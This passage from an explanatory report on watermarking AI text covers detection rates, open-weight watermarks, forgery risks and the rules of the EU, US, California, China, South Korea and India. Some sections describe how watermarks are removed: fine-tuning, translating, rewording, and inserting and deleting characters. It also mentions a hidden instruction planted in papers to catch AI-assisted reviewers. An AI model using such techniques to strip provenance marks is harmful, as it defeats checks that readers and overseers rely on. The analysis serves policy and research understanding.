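If the model only corrected errors, about 94% of deceivers would have to remove the mark before assisted writers outnumbered them among those flagged. If it chose half the words, 12% of deceivers removing it would be enough. If it translated all 370 answers, assisted writers would be the majority even if no deceivers removed it. The critics' argument therefore depends at least as much on how heavily honest students use a model as on how many deceivers remove the mark.

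Some students pay for rewriting tools, which suggests that assisted writers might remove the mark too. If the same share of both groups did so, there would be fewer flags, but each group's share of them would stay the same.

Mowshowitz mainly worries that cheats will use a missing mark as a defence. In the example with light editing, 12% of all answers are generated. Among unflagged answers, the generated share is about 3% if nobody removes the mark, 8% if half the deceivers do, and 11% if nine in ten do. In that last case, a teacher learns almost nothing from a missing mark, because the share is close to the 12% among all answers.

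### Models that anyone can run

Text from an open-weight model may have no watermark to remove. Most watermarks work during sampling, and anyone who downloads the model controls that step and can leave the watermark out.

Researchers have therefore tried to build watermarks into the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such scheme with a mathematical guarantee. The scheme adds a small random amount to the model's score for each token, which makes some words slightly more likely wherever they could appear. To test a text of around 300 tokens, the detector adds up the amounts for the different tokens in it.

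They proved that nobody can remove this watermark without ruining the model, as long as the attacker's knowledge of good text is limited. The condition is necessary because someone who could train an equally good model would not need the watermarked one. But Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) note in *OpenStamp* that the scheme favours the same words everywhere, so in practice an outsider can work out the pattern and defeat the watermark.

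OpenStamp uses many green lists and chooses between them according to the meaning of the text so far. This choice is built into the model's final layer, so ordinary sampling produces watermarked text. The detector compares the text's likelihood under the watermarked and original models. It found at least 99% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. *MarkTune* (2025) also reports that a watermark in the weights can come close to an ordinary one in quality and detectability.

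A developer who uses OpenStamp has to keep the model's original weights secret, so the method can't protect a model that is already public. Its scores are also harder to interpret than a green-list count. The typical score for unmarked text depends on where the text came from, so no single formula gives the probability of a chance match.

The main difficulty is that people modify the models they download. Many fine-tune them (train them further on their own text) for reasons unrelated to watermarks. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) reports that OpenStamp still detected 86% to 95% of texts after the model was compressed or pruned, but 29% on one model and 12% on another after 500 steps of fine-tuning.

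Newer watermarks are harder to remove. The one in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) was still detected 60% to 66% of the time after 1,000 training steps, compared with 17% to 39% for two older methods, at a false positive rate of 1%. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports 70% detection after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500, with a higher false positive rate of 5%. The tests used different models and training, so they don't show which method is best.

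A student who downloads a watermarked model and uses it without modifying it would produce watermarked text, perhaps without knowing it. That fits the supporters' argument about ordinary users. But only one person needs the skill to remove the watermark, because that person can publish the modified model for everyone else. Older open-weight models without a watermark will also remain available.

### When the mark points to the wrong person

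Someone can also make a text look watermarked when it shouldn't. If a model's output describes a medicine as "safe" and someone changes the word to "unsafe", Google's detector would still attribute the text to the model, because one new word affects at most five scores. A watermark that survives more editing leaves more room for this kind of misuse.

A watermark can also implicate someone who never used the model. A rival could have a model rewrite a journalist's article and post the new version under her name. The detector would correctly identify the text as a model's output, but it couldn't show who had used the model.

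According to *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), current schemes offer "limited protection against false attribution". The paper's scheme uses digital signatures that stay valid after small changes. Nobody can make the detector flag a text that is far from anything the model wrote. The "unsafe" example would still be flagged, because it differs from a real answer by only one word, but the detector would also identify the original, which would reveal the change. The guarantee covers replacements, not insertions or deletions.

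Work on unforgeable watermarks is still largely theoretical. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) proves one scheme unforgeable for a simplified model in which every token is equally likely. An unforgeable watermark also wouldn't help a researcher who had a model polish her paper, because her text really is close to the model's output. Recovering that output wouldn't show that she had written the draft.

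Nemecek and colleagues warn that a person wrongly linked to a model can contest the result only through the company's own detector. They want companies to publish their detectors' error rates and offer a way to dispute a result that doesn't depend on the company alone.

ICML's organisers had an easier task, because they could look for the two phrases in a flagged review. They checked every case by hand to make sure the reviewer wasn't merely pointing out the hidden instruction, and they rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. A statistical watermark has no visible phrase for a person to check, so the journalist in the example would need other evidence, such as a dated copy of her original article. The company's records might show that someone else's account had produced the rewritten version, but she couldn't search them herself.

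## How the European Union weighed it

The European Union requires AI companies to mark AI text, even though a determined user can remove the mark. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires marking only as far as is technically feasible and exempts some kinds of editing. Under a separate rule in the same article, organisations that publish AI text on matters of public interest may have to tell readers that it came from AI.

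Two later documents add detail to the Act. The European Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out technical measures that companies can adopt to show they comply. On 20 July 2026, the Commission issued guidelines on which texts the Act covers. The guidelines matter most to assisted writers, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

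### The duty to mark

Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems under their own name, to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". American and Chinese companies have the same duty if they offer their systems in the EU. The duty also covers text that mixes a person's words with a model's.

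The law requires the mark to be detectable, so the provider must also supply a means of detecting it. Marking and detection together must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. In the Commission's reading, a reliable detector recognises the provider's text accurately in normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations or deliberate attacks.

No text watermark could meet an absolute standard of robustness, but the Act requires these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible". It also takes account of the type of content, the costs and the state of the art. The Commission explains that a provider doesn't have to use a technique that is not yet developed or on the market, and that the state of the art need not include experimental research. So companies can probably wait to adopt the unforgeable watermarks that researchers are still working out.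 But feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, so a start-up with too few engineers can't argue on that basis that a method its rivals use is infeasible.

The law covers open-source AI systems but not a model published on its own. A developer who only releases a model's weights has no duty under Article 50, but a company that builds a chatbot on those weights and offers it in the EU does. The first draft of the Code would have required signatories to build marks into open weights during training. The final text only encourages developers to add marks at the model level.

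The Commission also addresses the fear that a watermark could identify the person using the AI. It writes that companies should not process information about a text's creator for marking and detection. Giving each customer a separate watermarking key would be hard to reconcile with that.

### Which edits are exempt

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act had no duty to mark text, so it needed no exemption for editing. The final Act includes the duty but exempts providers to the extent that their systems "perform an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives proportionality as the reason for the exemption.

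In the Commission's view, text with minor AI corrections is exempt from marking even if the system that made them can also write text. A chatbot's provider need not mark an essay if the chatbot only fixes its commas, but must mark one that the chatbot writes from scratch. The recital could be read more narrowly, as covering only dedicated tools such as grammar checkers, because it describes the exempt systems as "primarily" assistive.

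Standard editing, in the guidelines, means preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. The examples of exempt work include:

- grammar and spelling correction
- polishing that leaves the substance, meaning, style and messaging unchanged
- formatting, and transcripts of conversations
- translation
- output from assistive technology that only transforms a disabled person's own input so that she can communicate.

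Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction.

When a researcher asks a model for more natural English, her paper may or may not need a mark. It is exempt if the model smooths a few phrases, but the model might instead rewrite whole paragraphs in a new style while keeping every claim intact. Under the Commission's general rule, editing goes too far if it materially affects meaning, style or intent, so a change of style alone would be enough. However, the Commission's example of rewriting that needs a mark mentions changes to style, structure and meaning together. The guidelines say to assess case by case how much a text has changed, which is awkward for a watermark because the program has to embed it before anyone can see the finished edit.

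The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May, treated translations and summaries as substantive changes that needed a mark, according to the law firm Covington. The final version, in July, exempted translation but not summaries. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, describes translation as now part of standard editing.

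Translation is an odd fit for that exemption, since a translator produces every word anew. The Act's other exemption, for systems that don't substantially alter the meaning of the input, would fit better. The Commission lists its examples under both exemptions together, so it doesn't have to say which one covers translation. This helps a novelist whose book a model translates into English, because the law no longer requires the English edition to be marked.

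It also leaves the loophole open for a student who has an AI-written Polish essay translated into English, because the Commission doesn't require that a person wrote the original.

The bigger limitation for assisted writers is that the exemption removes the duty to mark text but doesn't forbid marking, so a customer can't rely on Article 50 to demand an unmarked translation. Anthropic, for example, marks text even when the use is exempt.

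### How the Code changed

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed several layers of protection for text. By June 2026, the drafters had dropped some of them or made them optional.

| | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Watermark, plus a signed certificate of origin | Watermark |
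| Text in a file, such as a PDF | Watermark and signed metadata | Watermark and signed metadata |
| Short passages | No threshold, but a request for advice | No watermark required below 200 tokens |
| Logging of output | "Where necessary" to make up for weak marks | Optional, and not sufficient alone |
| Detection | Free, with confidence scores | Free, but companies may limit text detection to verified experts |
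| Ban on removal in the terms of use | All marks | Metadata only |
| Assisted and generated text | Two required categories | Distinction optional |

The European Commission (2026) took comments on the second draft until 30 March. SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* reports that this draft removed the distinction between AI-assisted and fully AI-generated content and made the labelling rules more flexible. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) adds that the draft required a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video, whereas the final Code made this one option among several.

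The drafters think current methods can achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens, and they expect the threshold to fall. Reported detection rates at that length vary widely, but the European Commission's published Code sets no minimum rate. Signatories must demonstrate low error rates, using their own tests until common benchmarks exist.

A user could try to avoid the watermark by requesting an essay in pieces of 190 tokens, but that would work only if the provider left short answers unmarked. The provider can't be sure how long an answer will be until the model finishes it, so the simplest system marks every answer from the start, though it can't detect much in a short one.

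Logging would have avoided some of these weaknesses, since a company with a copy of its output can search it for an exact match. The final Code lets companies add logging but not rely on it alone. Companies that keep logs must give users control over what is kept, and must delete the logs once they have served their purpose. This protects privacy better than the first draft did, but it loses a useful backup for when a watermark is faint.

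#### Who may run the detector

The Act is meant to help anyone who encounters AI content, but the Code allows companies to deny ordinary readers access to text detectors. Its drafters were concerned that weak results could mislead people. Companies must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. The restriction is supposed to end once text detection becomes more reliable.

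This stops a suspicious neighbour from testing an assisted writer's letter, but it lets a university test an essay, and false or misleading accusations do some of their worst damage at universities. The Code does not list employers, although its list is not exhaustive.

A company that receives a text to check must delete it immediately after checking it and may not use it for anything else. This addresses much of the risk to a journalist who checks a confidential document, though she still has to send it to the company if the detector runs on the company's servers. Users can also download a signed, dated result linked to the exact text. A student accused of using AI could use it to show that a teacher had tested an altered version of her essay.

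Detectors may report what proportion of a text the model generated or where the changes are, but the Code doesn't require it. The Code also no longer requires confidence scores, as the first draft did. A yes-or-no result therefore complies, though it gives a teacher less help in recognising light editing.

#### Removing marks and recording assistance

John Gruber's complaint that the Code would forbid people to reword Claude's text applies better to the first draft, which required companies to prohibit the removal of any mark. The final Code requires them to prohibit only the removal of metadata, so revising a sentence doesn't break the rule. Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools designed to circumvent any of the marks, but this doesn't bind an independent developer who hasn't signed.

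The drafters gave up more when they dropped the record of which steps a human took and which an AI took. Bontcheva and colleagues had proposed that AI systems keep this record where the technology allowed it. They also wanted publishers to label text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", with the second label covering a person's text that AI had rewritten. The record could have shown that the researcher wrote the first draft of her paper, though it would have worked best in files that keep metadata.

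The final Code encourages companies to record what their systems changed, and offers publishers separate EU icons for "generated" and "modified" content. Both are voluntary. In user tests in several member states, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand than icons without one.

### The duty to label published text

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI in their work. They must disclose that a text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not cover private use, such as the Commission's example of students who use AI to write their homework, though the provider still has to mark the text.

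Publication means making a text available to a fairly large and open-ended group of potential readers, so private correspondence and a company's internal newsletter don't count. Public interest is broad and includes politics, health, justice, consumer safety, and scientific or cultural developments open to public debate. An AI summary of a news article about a town council's decision would therefore need a label, while a fantasy novel would not.

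The deployer doesn't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, provided somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance, at least by checking the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system do the review isn't enough. If an editor approves an article and a colleague then has a model substantially rewrite it, the exception no longer applies. Readers must also be able to find contact details for whoever is responsible.

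The labelling rule lacks the exemption for editing that Article 50(2) makes from watermarking. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI translation of a human-written article needs no label because a person reviewed it. This implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest could need a label even though it needs no watermark.

Under the Code, publishers should put "AI" in capitals near the headline or at the top of the text when a label is necessary. They may use the EU icon or their own design.

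### Dates, fines and signatories

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The delay did not apply to the duty to label, so a publisher who generated an article in July and published it in September had to label it unless the review exception applied.

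Since 2 December, the marking duty has covered both old and new systems. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together to some degree by their next deadline, 2 February 2027. They could, for example, build a shared detector or add a public signal that shows which company's detector to use. A teacher who suspects AI but doesn't know which model a student used could then check more easily, if she had access.

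Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000.

National authorities enforce most of the rules, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The AI Office supervises marking when the same company supplies both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

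About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. The European Commission's list had grown to 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but they must still comply with Article 50 for any system they offer in the EU.

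Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show compliance, because authorities will mainly check whether it follows the Code. Companies that don't sign should expect to explain how their own measures compare with it. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, warned in June that much would still depend on how authorities interpreted the rules. The final guidelines have since settled how the rules apply to translation, but not where polishing ends and rewriting begins.

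### Four cases

The rules apply differently to a checked email, a translated letter, a speech and a news article.

| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the user label it? |
|---|---|---|
| An email after a grammar check | No | No |
| A private letter translated by a model | No | No |
| A minister's speech, written from notes | Yes | Only if published without proper review |
| An AI-written news article approved by an editor | Yes | No, if the review was substantive and someone takes responsibility |

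The email is the easiest case. Correcting its grammar is standard editing, and any watermark in the result would be hard to detect anyway. If the model also makes a long complaint shorter and more forceful, the provider must mark the new version because the changes go beyond grammar.

If a tenant writes a letter to her landlord in Polish and asks a model to translate it into English, the translation is exempt from the law's marking requirement, however freely the model chooses the English words. If she also asks the model to make the letter sound more threatening, the model is changing the tone and perhaps the meaning, and the exemption may no longer apply.

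Suppose a health minister gives a model a page of notes on hospital closures and gets back a 1,500-word speech. The model's provider must mark the text. If the minister only reads the speech aloud, the labelling duty probably doesn't apply, because the Commission defines publication in terms of readers. If the ministry posts the text on its website, it must label it unless someone with relevant knowledge has checked the substance, not just the typing, and the ministry takes responsibility for the text.

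A human speechwriter could produce the same text without a mark or label. EU law requires disclosure of AI use but not of human ghostwriting, so the audience still can't assume that the minister wrote an unlabelled speech.

The newspaper's AI provider must mark the article, and the mark may still be detectable after the editor's changes. But if she has checked the facts and the publisher takes responsibility, readers see no label. They probably can't run the detector either, although a fact-checker or a rival newspaper could ask for access.

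### Why the reviewed article needs no label

The Next Web complained in a headline that an AI-written article needs no label while a proofread email gets one. A translation would be a stronger example than the email, because translated text can carry a full watermark. May's draft guidelines required a mark on a translated letter but no label on an editor's AI-written article.

That description of the law has been out of date since July, when the Commission exempted translations. It also compared two different things, an invisible mark on the translation and a visible label on the article. The article needs an invisible mark, and neither text needs a visible label. But people who use Claude still get marked translations, so the change in the guidelines has not resolved their complaint.

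The review exception has a reasonable purpose. An editor who checks an article can catch invented facts, and a publisher who takes responsibility gives readers someone to hold to account. A visible label might also make readers distrust a carefully checked article, since participants in experiments had less trust in people who disclosed using AI.

However, this justification conflicts with the purpose the European Commission's Code gives for labels, which is to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. An editor's review can make an article more trustworthy, but it doesn't change who or what wrote it. The exception therefore removes the information the label was meant to give readers who want to know whether a journalist or a model chose the words.

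It may also be hard to check whether a review took place. Publishers without existing editorial procedures must describe their process and the staff assigned to it, but they don't have to record the review of each article. Suppose a site publishes 200 AI-written articles a day and has one editor working eight hours. She has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little for serious fact-checking. An authority could spot that from the staffing figures, but it would have much more trouble proving that a normally careful newsroom had skipped the check on one story.

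Assisted writers have a better complaint about how the rules treat human review than they do in the comparison with a translated letter. A newspaper can avoid a label by having a person review the text and take responsibility for it. But if the rewriting of the researcher's paper went beyond standard editing, the provider must watermark it, even if she checks every sentence and puts her name on it.

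## How the United States, China and other countries weighed it

The European Union's marking rules cover AI text but exempt some kinds of editing, a compromise few other governments have chosen. China's rules cover text that a model has edited as well as text it has written, but rely mainly on labels that readers can see. The United States has no national rule. California's and India's marking rules leave out text, so they don't require a mark on an essay polished with AI.

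The table shows the position in December 2026, except for AB 3211, a California bill that never became law.

| Rule | Covers text? | Exempts editing? | Who must mark or label | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Standard editing, including translation | AI providers; some publishers | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US federal law | No duty to mark | Not applicable | Nobody | None |
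| California AI Transparency Act | No | Minor changes to images, video and audio | AI providers | $5,000 per violation per day |
| California AB 3211, June 2024 version | Yes | Minor changes, such as spelling and grammar corrections | AI providers and large platforms | $1 million or 5% of worldwide revenue |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | No | AI providers, platforms and people who post | Set by other laws |
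| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | No exemption that CEPA mentions | AI providers | 30 million won |
| India's 2026 rules | No | Routine editing that keeps the meaning | Online platforms and AI services | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |

### Promises and proposals in Washington

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House they would develop ways to mark AI content. The promise covered only "audio or visual content", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 3211, *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). The mark had to identify the service or model but didn't have to identify the user.

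The companies gave no reason for leaving out text, but the difficulty of watermarking it may have been a factor. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) explains that a model usually has more ways to draw a picture than to write an answer, so an image has more room for a watermark.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included text in its definition of AI content. It required the Department of Commerce to develop standards for labelling AI content. NIST, the department's standards institute, published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in November 2024. The report surveys ways to mark and detect AI content but doesn't require companies to use them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which made little difference to writers because the order had never required anyone to mark text.

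Some members of Congress wanted to go further. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a bill in 2023 that would have required all AI models to watermark their output, and Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy proposed an AI Labeling Act. Congress passed a defence act with a prize competition for watermarking and detection technology. It also told the Department of Defense to test signed metadata on its official audio and video, as Srinivasan reports. But CEPA confirms that federal law still doesn't require anyone to watermark AI content.

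### Why California left out text

California's AI Transparency Act began as bill SB 942, and its first versions covered text. The March 2024 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), required a visible notice on AI-generated text and a free tool that anyone could use to check a text. Only images, audio and video needed a hidden mark in addition to the notice.

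The bill would have been harder on assisted writers than the EU's approach. A notice that every reader can see does them more harm than a watermark that only a few approved organisations can detect, and the summary of the bill lists no exemption for editing.

A coalition of technology companies objected that "there isn't a program that can watermark text", which would make the bill impossible to obey. The objection was partly misplaced, because this version of the bill didn't require a hidden mark on text. The claim was also wrong, since OpenAI had built a prototype text watermark in 2022. CCIA, an industry association in the coalition, repeated the claim in June in its *Floor Alert CA SB 942 Oppose as amended* (2024), a month after Google had announced a watermark for text.

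By then, the bill no longer required any disclosure in text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) says this was because putting disclosures into text was "not yet feasible at scale". The committee worried that the words "other digital content" might still cover text. The Act as passed avoids this by listing only images, video and audio.

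The analyses don't show whether the industry's letters persuaded the legislators, and they don't give protecting assisted writers as a reason for dropping text. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, had warned that AI detectors would often flag text by non-native speakers, but it was describing style-based detectors. The Assembly committee replied that a company would only have to recognise its own system's output, which is easier, and could do so by keeping a record of everything the system produced.

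Assisted writers' protection in California therefore depends on doubts about whether text watermarks work. If legislators come to believe that they do, the recorded reason for leaving text out of the Act will no longer hold, and the Act has no exemption for editing text that would protect these writers.

### How California changed its Act

The Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amendment known as AB 853, delayed it until August. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the Act's definition of an AI system includes text generators, although its duties don't cover their text. A chatbot that generates both text and images therefore has to mark only the images.

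The academics who chaired the EU code's working group on marking praised the Act in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) and called the European rules "aligned" with California's. This is fair for images, audio and video, but not for text.

A larger amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026. The bill (CalMatters, 2026) extends the Act to small providers by removing a threshold of one million monthly users. It also drops the duty to offer customers a visible label. The hidden mark must now record whether the system created the content or altered it, which would help assisted writers if the requirement applied to text. The EU made a similar record optional.

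SB 1000 exempts "minor modifications" such as cropping a picture or removing background noise from a recording. It has no similar exemption for text because the Act still doesn't cover text. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, repeats almost word for word a sentence from the committee's 2024 analysis, which said that how to watermark text is "far less clear" than how to watermark images. Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years when the committee wrote this in June 2026.

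The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a company that broke one requirement for a year could owe about $1.8 million. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

#### People who speak with AI voices

In California, the closest debate to the one over assisted writing concerned speech. Disability Rights California wrote to legislators about people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy, who may use AI voices in place of their own to say words they have chosen. The group warned that a mark on the recording "risks mischaracterizing human-authored speech as synthetic content" and might reveal the speaker's disability.

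The group suggested exempting such tools. The bill's author feared that an outright exemption would help people avoid disclosure, and proposed instead that the hidden mark record whether the system is mainly assistive technology. The final law exempts these systems until 2029, with a penalty of $50,000 a day for falsely claiming that a system qualifies. After that, it requires the mark to include this information.

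From 2029, the mark should therefore make people less likely to mistake the speaker's words for a machine's. But it makes the group's other worry worse, because anyone who checks the recording could learn that the speaker probably has a disability. A text watermark that identified a tool for writers with dyslexia would create the same problem.

### The California bill that covered text

AB 3211 came closer to the EU's compromise. It would have required providers to put a hidden watermark in text, images, audio and video that their systems had "produced or significantly modified". The bill counted a person's content as "nonsynthetic" if it had only minor modifications, and gave spelling and grammar corrections as an example.

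A modification counted as minor if it did not significantly change the content or meaning as a reader would perceive them. Proofreading an email would clearly have counted as minor. Polishing the researcher's paper might also have counted if the model kept all her claims, because the definition didn't mention style. Translation would have been harder to classify, since the model keeps the meaning but produces every word.

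In *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that the bill could work for text, especially short text. It imagined a watermark that used the word "banana" ten times. Nobody would notice this in a document of tens of thousands of words, but it would ruin a passage of 100. The committee concluded that watermarks inevitably reduce quality and do more damage to shorter texts.

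The comparison is misleading for the watermarks that Google and Anthropic now use, which don't add words. These watermarks are hard to detect in a short passage, but they don't spoil the text.

Large online platforms would also have had to tell readers whether content was fully synthetic, partly synthetic, nonsynthetic or nonsynthetic with minor modifications. They would have had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and label deceptive AI text that users posted. For text without a watermark, that would probably have meant style-based detectors, which could have mislabeled the writing of people who never used a model.

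The bill originally allowed a fine of up to $1 million or 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher, for a single violation. The Assembly committee calculated that Meta could have been fined $6.7 billion. The bill's author, Assembly Member Buffy Wicks, later agreed to lower the maximum to $500,000, and by late August it was $100,000.

The last version of the bill, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), also no longer covers text, only images, video and audio. Its list of harms includes defamation in place of academic dishonesty, which was in the April version. The bill itself gives no reasons for these changes.

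On 31 August 2024, the Senate moved AB 3211 to its inactive file at the request of Senator Lena Gonzalez, and the bill went no further. The official entry doesn't include a reason. The bill no longer required text watermarks by then, so they can't have been what finally stopped it.

### Visible and hidden labels in China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require both a label that readers can see and a label in the file's data. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) provides an English translation.

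The visible label can go at the beginning, middle or end of a text, or beside it in an app. A national standard specifies its format, such as the letters "AI" in the text or as a superscript, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. If users can download or copy the output, the label has to go with it. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu AI's chatbot, Qingyan, adds a disclaimer to copied text.

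The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them, so a company can comply without putting a pattern in the words. If someone copies a paragraph out of the file and deletes the disclaimer, neither required label remains. The measures forbid "malicious" deletion, but a disclaimer is much easier to remove than a watermark that runs through the whole text.

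While a Chinese label is still attached, it may reveal more about the writer than a zero-bit watermark does. The provider could look up the label's reference number in its records and perhaps find the account that produced the text.

#### No exemption for editing

China's measures don't exempt editing. They build on its 2022 rules for "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated and AI-altered content. Those rules require hidden labels on content "generated or edited" with a service, according to Conventus Law. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* adds that they require visible labels where the public might otherwise be confused. The services they list include chatbots and writing tools that generate or edit text as a person would.

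The measures don't set a minimum amount of editing. A provider could argue that correcting one comma doesn't produce AI-generated content, but writers lack the explicit rule they could rely on in the EU.

#### Asking for a copy without the label

A user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider can refuse, or it can agree if its terms explain that the user is responsible for labelling the text. If it agrees, it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months and still put a hidden label in the file.

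A novelist who wants a clean manuscript can request text without the label, but she gives up some privacy because the company has to keep a record that she used the model. Someone writing under a pseudonym might prefer to accept the label and delete her chats, if the company lets her.

Users who post AI-generated content on a platform must declare it. The platform then adds a notice to the post, and the wording depends on the evidence:

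- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the notice states that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content, the notice states that it might be AI-generated.
- If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform finds "other traces" of AI, the notice states that it suspects AI.

The last of these rules could affect people who wrote without a model. Pasted text has no metadata, so a platform may have to judge it by style, and the measures set no limit on false positives. They forbid harming other people's lawful rights through improper labels, which might help someone whose work a platform has wrongly labelled, but they don't describe a way to appeal.

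The measures leave penalties to other laws and regulations. The law professor Zhang Linghan says in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* that they aim to stop false and harmful information as far as possible "without affecting the user experience". That purpose has little to do with who deserves credit for a text, which may be why the measures barely address the difference between editing and writing.

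### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers text but lets providers choose how to disclose AI use, except for deepfakes, which need a clear label. CEPA lists watermarks, pop-ups and notices in the interface among the options.

The effect of the Korean law on assisted writers and their readers depends largely on whether a company chooses a pop-up or a watermark. A pop-up does the writer almost no harm, since she already knows she is using AI and the text she copies carries no mark, but it gives her readers no information. A watermark gives readers some information and puts the writer at risk of being flagged. Fines can reach 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose them for at least the first year.

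India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to require labels on realistic AI-generated audio and visual content, so the rules don't cover an essay or a letter. They exempt routine or good-faith editing that doesn't materially change the meaning, as well as changes that only improve accessibility or translate the content. A platform that doesn't follow the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

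India's rules don't cover text, so their exemption doesn't affect essays. But the exemption's test would be useful in a law that did cover text. The test is whether the meaning has changed, as in AB 3211, whereas the European Commission's guidelines suggest that a change of style alone can be enough to require a mark. A polished paper with all its claims intact would have a stronger case for exemption under the Indian test.

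### One polished article under different rules

Suppose the researcher writes an article about her study, asks a chatbot to make the English more natural, and posts the result on a large social platform.

In California, neither the chatbot's provider nor the platform has to mark or label her text, so she has no legally required mark to explain, but her readers can't tell her article from one that a model invented. Readers in South Korea could also be unable to tell if the provider relies on a pop-up.

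In China, the text she copies may come with a visible label. If she obtains a clean copy and declares her use of AI, the platform has to add a notice that the article might be AI-generated. The same notice would appear on an article that someone had generated from a one-line request, so it could easily make readers doubt research that she did herself.

AB 3211 would have come closest to giving readers the information they need. The platform would have labelled her article "nonsynthetic with minor modifications" if the model had corrected only her grammar, and "partially synthetic" if it had significantly changed some passages. But pasted text has no metadata, so the platform would have had to tell the two apart from the watermark. A score alone wouldn't have been enough, and even a watermark that carried a message could contain only what the provider had recorded when it produced the text.

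The provider is better placed to make that distinction because it has both her draft and the edited version. It could give her a signed record of the changes to attach to the article. None of these laws requires such a record for text, although California now requires a simpler one for pictures, video and sound.

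## What the AI companies chose

Outside the EU, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to watermark text. If the researcher lives in Chicago, polishing her article with Claude can add a watermark, but polishing it with ChatGPT doesn't. Her readers probably can't check for one, because the companies also decide who may use their detectors.

### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI had a prototype watermark by late 2022 but kept it out of ChatGPT for almost four years. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had an unreleased tool to catch students cheating with ChatGPT. OpenAI then confirmed this in an update to an older blog post, according to The Decoder (2024).

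The updated post, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), says the watermark is highly accurate and withstands local changes. But it says bad actors could easily remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. They could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between each word and the next, then delete those characters themselves. Deleting them changes the tokens before each word, so the detector computes the wrong scores.

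OpenAI was also concerned about people who use a model to help them write. Its research suggested that a watermark could affect some groups more than others and might "stigmatize use of AI as a useful writing tool for non-native English speakers".

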